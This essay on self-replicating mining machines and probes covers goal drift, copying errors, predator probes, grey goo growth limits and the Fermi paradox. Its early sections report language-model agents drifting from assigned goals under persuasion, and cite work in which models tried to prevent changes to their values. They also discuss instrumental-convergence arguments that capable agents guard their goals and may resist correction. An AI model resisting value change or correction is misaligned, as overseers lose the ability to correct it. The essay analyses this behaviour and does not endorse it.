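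Many people would call some of these violations good judgement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. For example, a mining robot that builds extra machines after a rockfall might be drifting from its goal or adapting acceptably.

A drift score also doesn't always show what went wrong. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal drops out of the agent's later working record, from "binding drift", in which the agent keeps the goal but loses track of what it refers to. A miner with binding drift might keep the rule about stopping at 1,024 machines but apply it to the wrong group, so repeating the rule would not help much.

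### How much carries over to robots

These experiments show that an agent can move away from its assigned goal without damage to its hardware or program, but they don't establish a rate of drift for robots. The drift took place within a single working record while the underlying model stayed the same, so wiping the record would probably remove the drift. A miner with a fixed program has no comparable record. Much of the drift in these tests also came from persuasion, such as emails from unhappy pension trustees, which such a miner would not receive.

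The results are more relevant if a language model plans the fleet's work, which is now plausible. Such a planner would read a long history full of copying, and its tendency to continue patterns would push it towards more copying. However, the agents in these studies chose between two goals that the researchers had supplied, and none invented a goal of unlimited growth. Arike and colleagues also warn that real agents are unlikely to face such simple choices or such persistent pressure.

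A fleet that relies on a few machines to police the others could also lose that protection if those machines began to behave like miners. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a theoretical model in which agents with different roles end up taking nearly identical actions because their general training outweighs the weak evidence about their particular jobs. Nobody has observed this in a robot fleet.

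### Would a capable machine protect its goal?

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that drift should become less of a problem as machines become more capable, because almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification.

1. The agent judges each option by how well it serves its present goal.
2. One option is to change that goal, or to let something else change it.
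3. The agent predicts that its future self, with a different goal, would do less for the present one.
4. It therefore rates the change as a bad option and tries to prevent it.

A capable miner might therefore keep several copies of its goal, compare them regularly and repair any that a cosmic ray had altered. A simple miner cannot make the prediction in the third step, so it would do this only if an engineer had built in the checks. Less capable machines therefore seem likely to drift more easily. Omohundro allowed that an agent might sometimes gain by changing its goal, for example so that a blackmail threat no longer worked.

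Tom Everitt and colleagues later proved a version of the argument for perfectly rational agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goal. Real machines are not perfectly rational, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the consequences depend on how an agent falls short. An agent that knows the world imperfectly but always chooses the best option given what it believes loses some value, and the loss doesn't increase over time. An agent that makes slightly bad choices can drift exponentially.

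This happens because agents in this model discount the future, multiplying the value of an outcome by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay. An agent that can make errors worth up to ε today may accept a change to itself that loses it far more later, because the discounted loss still looks small. The worst-case loss after t steps is ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ), which is everything the agent could have achieved. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss starts at 0.01 and could reach the maximum of 100 after about 920 steps. With γ = 0.9, the agent gives less weight to the future and could lose everything in about 67 steps. By contrast, an agent with γ = 0.99 whose only fault is an error of 0.01 in its goal never loses more than 2 out of 100.

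These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. The assumption about rewriting matters a great deal for miners, because a machine with its program in read-only memory can't make a bad decision about changing it, however crude the machine is. So the theory implies that the machines most exposed to this kind of drift are those capable enough to alter themselves but not good enough at choosing how, which is a narrower claim than "less capable machines drift more".

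The experiments don't show a simple relationship between capability and drift either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more capable models that Arike and colleagues tested, was the best at switching goals. But when simply instructed to maximise profit, it and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 for drift, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. All four models faced the same kinds of pressure, and the researchers concluded that capability alone did not explain the differences between them. Resisting an argument is also different from guarding a goal against future change. On guarding goals, the researchers cite earlier work in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This is some evidence that the tendency Omohundro described occurs at least occasionally.

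The argument also faces a philosophical objection. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* claims that an agent which abandons its goal does nothing irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to get anything she wants. A critic who gave this example in the paper's online discussion replied that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still has the goal and knowingly lets it lapse.

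The critic seems right about Marian, but for machines the dispute matters less than how they evaluate the future. Another participant in the discussion distinguished two ways of doing this. An agent that scores all future states by its current valuation has a reason to keep its goal. An agent that scores each state by whatever valuation it will hold at that time would want to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Builders could in principle produce either kind, or a machine that never considers the matter. The paper's defenders accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They deny only that rationality requires keeping the goal, so an engineer can't rely on intelligence alone to keep a miner's goal in place.

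Goal protection would also not help if a receiver failed, an upper bound was missing or the operator was gone, because in those cases the goal is already intact. It could even make these problems harder to fix, since Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. A miner built to preserve its goal would preserve a badly written one too, and might treat its builders' new instructions as corruption to repair.

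## Do copying errors lead to runaway growth or to breakdown?

A fault in one machine matters to a fleet mainly if the copies inherit it, and predictions differ about what inherited faults would do to replicating probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared in 1983 that a mutated probe might escape the limit on its reproduction and that its descendants would turn the galaxy's matter into more probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) sets out this argument and disputes it. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, expects the copies to get worse until they can no longer copy themselves. The two predictions are compatible because Kowald considers errors in the copying machinery, while Sagan and Newman consider errors in the limit on reproduction.

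### Kowald's model of breakdown

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, wants to explain why spacecraft have found no alien probe in the asteroid belt, where he would expect one to land. In his model each probe has a functional status, S, which is 1 for the original. Every copying multiplies S by a quality factor q, a number below 1, so after n generations

S(n) = qⁿ

A worse probe also takes longer to copy itself. The replication time is

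T(n) = k / (S(n) − Sd)

where k sets the overall speed and Sd is the level of function below which a probe can't build a working copy at all. As S falls towards Sd, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the replication time grows without limit.

Kowald chose q = 0.95, k = 425 and Sd = 0.1. Each generation therefore loses 5% of its parent's function, and the first copy takes 500 years. He assumed that the stars are 5 light years apart and that the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, so travel adds another 500 years per generation.

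| Generation | Function left | Years to build the copy | Distance from home (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 100 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 | 150 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 200 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 |

In the 45th generation, about 225 light years from home, the probes' function falls below 10% and copying stops. The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. Without errors, they would have covered all 225 light years in 45,000 years.

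This decline can happen without any change in the software. Machines don't cut, weld or weigh perfectly, and a lathe that cuts slightly off-centre makes slightly off-centre parts for the next lathe. When each new machine is built from instructions, a bent drill in the parent isn't copied, but a damaged tool that makes other tools can still pass on its fault. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, who calls this "physical mutation", in which a faulty robot arm working from an unchanged blueprint builds arms that tend to have the same fault.

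The formula produces a breakdown for every q below 1, as Kowald acknowledges, so the decline is built into the model. How soon the breakdown occurs depends on q. A loss of 1% per generation would allow about 229 generations and a reach of over 1,100 light years. To cross the galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light years wide, the probes would have to keep the loss to about 0.01%.

Breakdown at Kowald's rate would protect distant stars, but it would come far too late to protect an asteroid mining site. If each machine makes two copies, the fortieth generation would have about a trillion members, all still able to replicate. Reaching that generation would take about 250 times as long as making the first copy, or about 250 years if the first copy takes a year.

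### Would builders accept a line that fails?

Kowald agrees that builders could make a probe that avoids this fate, but he thinks they would have no reason to. Distant stars are less of a military threat and add less to science, and even a line of probes that copied itself without errors would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they abolish ageing.

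Accuracy also takes time. Strict inspection rejects more parts and needs more inspection machines, which the probe must also build. Very sloppy work is slow too, because badly made equipment runs badly. Replication is fastest at some intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the level needed to avoid eventual collapse. However, he draws his curve of replication time against accuracy without numbers, and he doesn't show that its lowest point must fall there.

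The economic reasoning fits a mining company quite well, since a company that wants ten doublings doesn't need a hundredth. But saving money on copying accuracy wouldn't usefully limit replication. To keep 90% of the original's function in the tenth generation, the company would have to hold losses to about 1% per generation, and at that rate, by Kowald's formula, the line would continue for more than 200 generations.

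Living cells show that a self-copying system can keep its error rate steady. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are themselves partly made of protein, so faulty ribosomes can make worse ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists asked whether this would end in a collapse they called an error catastrophe. Kowald explains that the models they developed have a critical accuracy, below which each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last. Cells normally operate above it, where the error rate settles at a constant level.

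Suppose each new machine loses 5% of its function to new faults and also inherits a fraction b of its parent's loss. If b is one half, the loss over successive generations is 5%, 7.5%, 8.75% and so on, never exceeding 10%. If b is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until the machines fail. Kowald's formula corresponds roughly to b = 1, where inherited faults are never repaired.

To bring b below 1, a machine has to check its work against a standard that doesn't come from its parent's worn tools. Human toolmakers have long done this by grinding three rough plates against each other in turn to make flat reference plates, and by measuring length against the wavelength of light. A replicator that could do the same would have a stable error rate. The accuracy a line needs to continue indefinitely is therefore physically possible, but each machine would also have to make the extra equipment.

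### Eigen's limit and what checksums can do

The instructions face a different threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 for the molecules at the origin of life. Let p be the chance of an error in each symbol and L the number of symbols. A copy comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^L, which is close to e^(−pL). Now suppose that perfect machines leave σ times as many copies as faulty ones. The perfect version can hold its place in the population only if σ × e^(−pL) is greater than 1, which means

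L < ln σ / p

If the instructions are longer than this, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the original text disappears.

The description of the 1980 lunar seed is 272 billion bits long. With σ = 2, ln σ is 0.69, so p must be below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², or one error in roughly 400 billion bits. Freitas and Merkle report that Eric Drexler's design for a minimal molecular assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Those are mechanical operations, but if a machine copied bits with that error rate, its instructions could be no longer than 69 million bits, and each copy of the lunar seed's description would contain about 2,700 errors.

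Digital storage makes this problem easy to solve. If the machine keeps three copies of its instructions and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error gets through only when at least two copies are wrong in the same place. The error rate falls from p to about 3p², so a rate of one in 100 million becomes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, well within the limit. Wiley makes the same point with ordinary computer memory, which recharges every bit thousands of times a second and almost never leaves an error uncorrected.

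The Nadjs argued in a letter in Physics Today that infallible copying would need infinite energy. Even if that is so, a fleet only needs an error rate low enough for the number of copies it will make, and a little redundancy can lower the error rate a lot.

A checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a long file, provides a test for any damage that remains. If the file changes, the recalculated number will almost certainly differ. Freitas and Merkle describe a replicator that uses this number as an activation key. If the number is wrong, the machine halts construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A 32-bit checksum would miss random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. The parent could check each copy's instructions before releasing it, and the offspring could check them again before copying itself.

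A checksum can't detect a worn tool, because the file describing the tool is still correct. The machine would need to measure the tool itself, with gauges that also wear. Learned behaviour has a similar weakness. In AI, "model collapse" is the decline of models when developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the resulting loss of diversity in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. If each miner's controller learned only from its parent's records, the fleet might decline in a similar way, even with every file copied perfectly.

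### Why selection favours a lost limit

Eigen's formula also shows why a replication limit is hard to keep. Selection removes only errors that make a machine leave fewer copies. If faulty machines copied themselves as often as sound ones, σ would be 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, selection would protect no instructions. A machine that has lost its replication limit leaves more copies than a sound one, so selection favours it.

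A line can therefore copy itself accurately enough to survive and still lose its limit. Suppose the error rate is one in a trillion bits. About 76% of copies of the 272-billion-bit description would be perfect, and the line would be safely within Eigen's threshold. Now suppose that changing any one of 1,000 of those bits disables the limit and leaves everything else working. Each copy then has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing its limit.

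If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of N copies loses its limit is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N. That chance is about one in a million for the company's fleet of 1,024 machines, 63% for a billion copies, and over 99% for five billion. A small fleet that stops on time is fairly safe from this kind of error. The risk is much greater for a project to build billions of machines, even if every machine is supposed to stop.

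The faulty machine has no advantage while the sound machines are still multiplying, since it copies itself no faster than they do. Its advantage begins when they reach their limit and stop, because every new machine after that descends from it.

Selection could then change the faulty line further. Suppose its members still spend a tenth of their time sending metal home, and one of them loses the instructions for doing so. That machine and its descendants can copy themselves in nine-tenths of the usual time, so their numbers relative to the others double about every nine cycles. If the machine started as one in a million, its descendants would equal the rest in number after about 180 cycles, provided the supply of ore and working machines lasted that long. The machines would end up doing almost nothing except copying, a form of goal drift that requires no learning.

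But the one-in-a-billion figure applies only if the instructions are unprotected. With the majority vote, the same calculation gives about three chances in a billion trillion per copy, so a careful designer can make random bit errors a very unlikely cause of runaway growth. Voting doesn't protect against a limit that an engineer set wrongly in all three copies, or against a fault outside the instructions, such as the burnt-out receivers.

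Wiley also thinks the danger from copying errors is small, based on a comparison with cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star, whereas the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. He therefore puts the risk for the whole galaxy at about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, before allowing for good engineering. This assumes that the probes' safeguards are at least as good as those of cells, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The designers of the first replicators would have had no comparable chance to test theirs.

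### Can a designed machine gain new abilities by accident?

A machine can lose a limit through one change, but gaining an ability, such as refining a new ore, would take many, and there are good reasons to doubt that copying errors would supply them. Freitas and Merkle give three conditions for evolution by natural selection: the machines multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and the copying is sometimes inexact in ways that later generations inherit. They recommend making copying as exact as possible and ruling out both the exchange of instructions between machines, which is the equivalent of sex, and any mechanism that lets the instructions grow longer. Von Neumann, by contrast, chose a design that could survive some mutations because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, he was interested in how machines could become more complex over generations, but a mining company has no need to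 copy that feature.

Drexler, whose books made nanotechnology widely known, argues that most designed machines couldn't evolve much. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) includes his summary of the argument. An evolving system has to keep working and competing after each small, uncoordinated change. Engineers can change many parts at once, and their half-finished designs don't have to work. As a result, in most of their products, a random change to one part stops the whole from working. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a machine built for manufacturing would therefore be very unlikely to acquire the abilities of a free-living replicator by accident.

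Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* argues that a single mutation in a machine's instructions could change many of its parts together. Widening a pipe from a quarter of an inch to half an inch also means changing its fittings, valves and supports, which might take ten mutations if each part were specified separately. But if the instructions are highly compressed and specify the pipe's width only once, with everything else calculated from it, one changed bit could alter all the parts. Modern design software often works this way, so the argument has some practical force. However, it applies only to changes of size or number within a design, so a single altered number couldn't add a chip plant to a mining robot.

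A reader of the Futurismic post also objected that some programs keep working after losing random sections of their code. This seems true, and it makes a replication limit less reliable, because such a program will also keep working after losing its stopping rule.

The brittleness argument gives strong reason to doubt that copying errors would give robots new abilities, but it does little to rule out errors that remove their restraints. If the argument is right, a runaway fleet would still have the limits of its original design. It would need the same ores and sunlight, and it couldn't develop a way to make its own vitamin parts, the components that must be supplied from outside.

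### Evolution inside a computer

Biologists have watched self-copying programs evolve in Tierra, a simulated computer that Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware built around 1990. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and Tierra introduces random errors. Ray started with hand-written programs that could already replicate (*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, 1995). The ancestor program had 80 instructions and found the parts of its own code by searching for short marker patterns.

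Changing one bit in the marker for the beginning of the copying routine makes it identical to the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its own length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying routine and cannot reproduce on their own. But when one of them searches for the missing marker, it can find the copying routine of a neighbouring program and run that instead. It is then a parasite, and because it has less to copy, it can reproduce faster than its host.

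In Tierra, parasites spread, resistant hosts appeared, and other programs emerged that exploited the parasites. Some later programs replicated on their own with far fewer instructions than the ancestor. These results count against the view that designed replicators can't evolve. They also show that a replicator that loses a part can appear to gain an ability, since the parasite began using its neighbours' copying code only because it had lost its own.

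Programs in Tierra survive copying errors more easily than ordinary software does, though. Ray used 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions purely as markers, and programs search for these patterns, so they can find a routine even when it has moved. Ordinary software looks for a routine at an exact address and would usually crash if the routine moved. Programs in Tierra also don't have to find ore or grind bearings, as a mining robot would. A robot that lost its copying machinery could use a neighbour's only if the neighbour's controls accepted its commands. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often a mining robot would evolve, but they are a good reason not to let replicators run one another's programs.

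### Probes that prey on other probes

The Nadjs' machines also lose a restraint without gaining an ability when they stop recognising their own kind and start mining one another. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could keep probes rare enough to explain why nobody has seen one.

Wiley objects that the predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which spread outwards at full speed. The predators travel no faster and also have to stop to copy themselves. A predator that arises east of the home star cannot catch the probes heading west before they reach the galaxy's edge. It can keep the original probes from reaching the stars beyond it, leaving a "predator shadow", and enough predators on all sides could enclose the whole expansion. Wiley thinks the necessary mutations would be too rare for that.

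Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators at one star, they are

dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The prey multiply at rate α until they approach K, the largest number the star can support. Encounters between prey and predators remove prey at rate β and add predators at rate δ, and predators die at rate γ. Forgan solved the equations for a network of 500 stars, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbouring stars.

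In his basic run, the numbers rise and fall for a while and then settle. At equilibrium there are γ/δ prey per star, which is 1,000 with his values, along with about 430 predators. Each star could have supported 20,000 prey, so predation removes 95% of them, but about half a million remain across the network. When Forgan varied growth rates or resources from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating, but large numbers of prey still survived. He concluded that predators can't explain the absence of visible probes.

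His parameters are illustrative. At his growth rate, a population without predators would double about once every 1.2 million years, whereas Freitas's probe would copy itself in a thousand years. He also assumed that each star has an unlimited supply of raw material. The more important assumption, in the second equation, is that predators can multiply only by eating prey, as foxes do.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is wrong for machines. A probe that starts mining other probes can presumably still mine rock. Their equations are

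dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from rock, and Bx is the conversion of prey into predators by mutation. Chen and colleagues assume that the predators' growth from rock exceeds their death rate (A > γ), that mutation is slower than the prey's growth (B < α) and that predators don't eat each other. They leave out the ceiling K because they expect it to be very large.

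With these changes the balance disappears. The predators multiply whether or not there are any prey, so their number eventually passes (α − B)/β, beyond which they remove prey faster than the prey can reproduce. The prey then decline to extinction, and the predators grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues ran an example with α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, starting with 300 of each kind, and found that the predators ended up growing at a rate comparable to that of the original probes without mutation. The result also holds without repeated mutation, when B is zero and the predators arise only once.

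Their assumption about rock is more plausible than Forgan's, because a mutation that removed self-recognition would be unlikely to also remove the ability to mine. But they model all the machines as being in one place, which leaves out Wiley's point about the chase. The omission matters a great deal in the galaxy but much less on an asteroid, where the machines work side by side. Predation there would probably replace one expanding population with another.

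Chen and colleagues also advise against designing a probe to stop gathering materials once it can no longer recognise its own kind. With that design, a mutation might produce predators that live only on other probes, and the population would cycle or level off instead of growing. The advice assumes a designer who wants the probes to spread. A mining company worried about runaway growth should prefer the design they reject, although on Forgan's numbers even predators that can't use rock would leave a large population of both kinds.

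## How fast and how far could a runaway population spread?

Wear, copying errors and predators can slow a population of replicators. If none of them stops it, its final size depends on which resource runs out first, and the time it takes to reach that size depends mainly on how fast it doubles.

A population that starts with mass M₀ and doubles every T years has, after t years, a mass of

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

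A seed of mass M₀ needs log₂(M/M₀) doublings to grow into a population of mass M. Logarithms grow slowly, so the size of the seed and the size of the site make little difference. Starting with a seed a thousand times heavier saves about ten doublings, and filling a site with a thousand times more usable material takes about ten more. The doubling time matters much more because the total growth time is proportional to it.

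This formula holds only while every machine can get all the energy and material it needs. Suppose a site can supply enough for S tons of new machinery a year. A population that doubles yearly builds its own mass each year, so it can keep doubling only until it weighs S tons. After that it adds S tons a year, however many machines there are, so its growth changes from exponential to linear.

Machines can raise S by moving outward to fresh supplies, but then the speed of their frontier limits their growth. In open space the volume inside the frontier grows with the cube of time, and on a surface or in a thin disc the area grows with the square. A population that grows with the cube of time doubles whenever its age increases by 26%. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000.

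### Eating the asteroid belt

The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. If a 100-ton seed doubled its mass every year and could use all of the belt's material, the machines would reach that mass in 54.4 years.

| Year | Mass of machines (tons) | Share of the belt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | almost none |
| 10 | 100 thousand | almost none |
| 20 | 105 million | almost none |
| 30 | 107 billion | 0.000004% |
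| 40 | 110 trillion | 0.005% |
| 48 | 28,000 trillion | 1.2% |
| 54 | 1.8 million trillion | 75% |

When the machines have used 1% of the belt, fewer than seven more doublings will use up the rest. Anyone who judged the danger by how much rock was left would see nothing alarming for more than 47 years. The mass of the machines is a better warning, since a company that ordered 100,000 tons of them should notice when there are 100 million tons.

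At the 52-year doubling time of Freitas's probe factory, the same growth would take about 2,800 years. Wear has a smaller effect than doubling time. If a fifth of the machines broke down each year, a population that would otherwise double annually would grow by 80% a year and take 64 years instead of 54 to reach the same size.

A shortage of energy would interrupt this growth early if the machines stayed where they landed. The lunar factory needs 1.7 megawatts to build 100 tons a year. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, at the belt's distance from the Sun, intercepts about 15 gigawatts of sunlight. Solar cells with 20% efficiency could turn that into enough power to build about 170,000 tons a year. The population would reach this limit after almost eleven doublings, having used about one six-millionth of the asteroid. Without more power, it would need another six million years to use the rest.

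The machines could get past this limit on their growth by putting solar collectors in space or by moving to other asteroids. Factories with the combined mass of the whole belt would need about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, so limited sunlight alone wouldn't stop the machines from consuming the belt. Travel time wouldn't stop them either, because a machine moving at 5 kilometres a second relative to the asteroids could reach the far side of the belt in about eight years.

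Scarce elements might leave much of the rock unused. Suppose the machines are 0.1% molybdenum and the rock contains two parts per million. Each kilogram of machine then requires the molybdenum from 500 kilograms of rock, so at most 0.2% of the belt can become machines. This limit would end the growth only nine doublings early, when the population weighed nearly five million trillion kilograms.

### Grey goo on Earth

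The best-known runaway-growth scenario involves much smaller machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler meant that replicators could outcompete living things and still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

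In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to work out how fast a runaway population could spread. He concentrated on machines that eat living matter, because it provides both carbon for their structure and chemical energy to run them. Ordinary rock contains plenty of material but very little energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock yields less than a millionth of a watt, while the microscopic machines he considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery.

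Robert Freitas took the smallest plausible replicator to have about 70 million atoms. Mechanical arms placing a million molecules a second could copy it in roughly 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce. The living world weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon, so carbon-based machines could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If copying time were the only limit, a single replicator could multiply to that mass in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished. If each copy had to be complete before it could start work, the same growth would take about three hours.

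Freitas then considered what this calculation leaves out, beginning with distance. Microscopic machines would drift at about the speed of the wind, roughly 10 metres a second, and would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. They would need only three days from a hundred evenly spaced starting points, and 40 minutes from a million. An attacker might distribute machines to that many places, but machines released by accident from one laboratory would still need about a month.

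A shortage of chemical elements could also slow the robots down. Published designs for them are up to 8% sulphur, but living matter contains only about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas thought designers could avoid most other shortages by choosing different materials.

Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building the machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. The Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer:

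P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T its absolute temperature, ε a measure of how well its surface radiates heat, and σ a physical constant. A limit on warming therefore limits the extra heat, which sets the maximum building rate. In Freitas's simplified model, 4 °C of warming allows about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat. Because the building rate is then fixed, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, and the last takes about 20 months.

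That result seems too long on Freitas's own figures. It implies that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. That is about five times the chemical energy he estimates living matter contains. But less than a quarter of living matter would become machines, and half of those machines would already exist when the last doubling began. Counting only the machines still to be built gives about 6 × 10²² joules and a last doubling of about two months. The earlier doublings under the heat limit would add roughly another two months, making about four in total.

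Plants would keep growing as the machines spread. Freitas estimated that nature could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year, so machines that consumed it more slowly than this might never use it all up. Slow machines would be harder to detect by their heat, but people would have far more time to find them by other means.

### Finney's objections

The programmer Hal Finney, in a mailing-list reply titled *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate but rejected his reassuring conclusion. He pointed out that the 20-month scenario makes sense only if the machines limit their own growth to avoid raising the global temperature noticeably. People would notice the loss of New York even without a noticeable rise in temperature.

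This is a strong objection, especially for a runaway caused by a defect. A machine that has lost its replication limit would keep replicating at full speed as the planet warmed, until heat damaged it or spoiled its food. In Freitas's table, machines that let the Earth warm until water boils complete the last doubling in about 12 days, even with his high estimate of the heat released.

Finney also doubted Freitas's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram, because plants fix carbon while dissipating only about 38 megajoules per kilogram. In another of Freitas's examples, warming the Earth to 27 °C lets the machines finish in about seven months. Finney calculated that they would finish in about three weeks if they dissipated 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100.

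Even at the theoretical best of 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would take around a quarter of an hour if the machines were to avoid boiling the water. The suggestion that the most efficient machines might finish in 76 seconds therefore goes too far. That figure comes from a calculation that ignores heat limits and assumes a copying time of one second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable.

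Finney's final complaint was that detecting the machines is not the same as stopping them. One of Freitas's proposed defences needs about 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Anyone able to build those robots would have far more advanced technology than whoever built the inefficient goo. Freitas's limits on how fast the goo could grow don't depend on whether such policing would work, and they are more convincing than his proposed defence.

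Like Phoenix and Drexler, Freitas thought it highly unlikely that machines able to consume the living world would arise by accident. His "grey lichen" would instead mine rock and run on sunlight. Even if it covered all the land, it would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the living world. A 100-ton factory like the lunar one, which sits on a platform 120 metres across, would be slower still. If it doubled yearly, its descendants would need about 34 years to cover the Earth's land, assuming that neither mountains nor human opposition slowed them.

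Freitas's "grey dust", which floats in the air and runs on sunlight, is the clearest example of growth changing from exponential to steady. The dust could go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to nearly all of it in three and a half hours. After that, new machines would only shade the others, and the dust would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

### From star to star

Distance limits expansion much more between the stars. If a probe and its copies doubled in number every 1,000 years, with no limit on travel, they would outnumber the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars after 37 doublings, or 37,000 years. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even light couldn't cross it in that time.

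If the galaxy has width D, the stars are a distance d apart, the probes travel at speed v and each stop to build copies takes a time C, then crossing takes

(D/d) × (d/v + C)

Using Kowald's figures of 5 light years and 1,000 years per hop, crossing the galaxy takes 20,000 hops, or 20 million years. Ships travelling at almost the speed of light would only halve this time, because the probes would still spend 500 years copying themselves at each stop.

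Doubling gives way to frontier growth very early. If there is one star in every cube of space 5 light years on a side, probes can reach about 4n³ stars within n hops of that length. By the fourteenth generation, about 70 light years from home, doubling would produce more probes than there are stars within reach. Most probes would then find their neighbouring stars already occupied, and only those near the edge could spread.

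Published estimates vary widely because they are based on different travel speeds and stops along the way. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* gives Michael Hart's 1975 figures, which are for living colonists instead of probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives Frank Tipler's figures and those for craft as slow as Voyager.

| Assumption | Time to cross or fill the galaxy |
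|---|---|
| Probes at about Voyager's speed | 2 billion years |
| Tipler's self-replicating probes | 300 million years |
| Hops of 5 light years and 1,000 years | 20 million years |
| Hart's colonists, with pauses to settle | 2 million years |
| Hart's colonists, without pauses | 650,000 years |

All these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of over ten billion years. Replication makes a large difference even when the frontier limits it. Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* simulated eight probes that each carried eight smaller ones and made no copies. They explored only about 4% of the galaxy in 292 million years.

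### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Tipler used these numbers in 1980 to argue that we are alone. A civilisation would have to pay for only a few probes, since they would copy themselves from local materials at each star. The probes could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of its age, and they would be hard to miss. According to Centauri Dreams, Tipler suggested that a probe could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across and put it in orbit. Because we have seen no sign of such probes, he concluded that no civilisation capable of launching them has ever existed in the galaxy.

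His timing is less secure than his argument. In his reply to critics in Physics Today, he assumed a speed of 30 kilometres a second for his cheapest probe. At that speed, crossing the galaxy would take a billion years in travel time alone. Expanding across it in 300 million years would require probes more than three times as fast, but either period is shorter than the galaxy's history.

Frank Drake, who began the modern search for alien radio signals, thought the real weakness in Tipler's argument was his readiness to "assume the possible to be the inevitable". In the same exchange, he doubted that anyone would pay for a mission whose results might arrive in 100,000 years. Jonathan Katz of the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned whether such a mission was possible at all. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could build machines able to turn rocks into rockets, and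 nobody has yet shown that it can be done.

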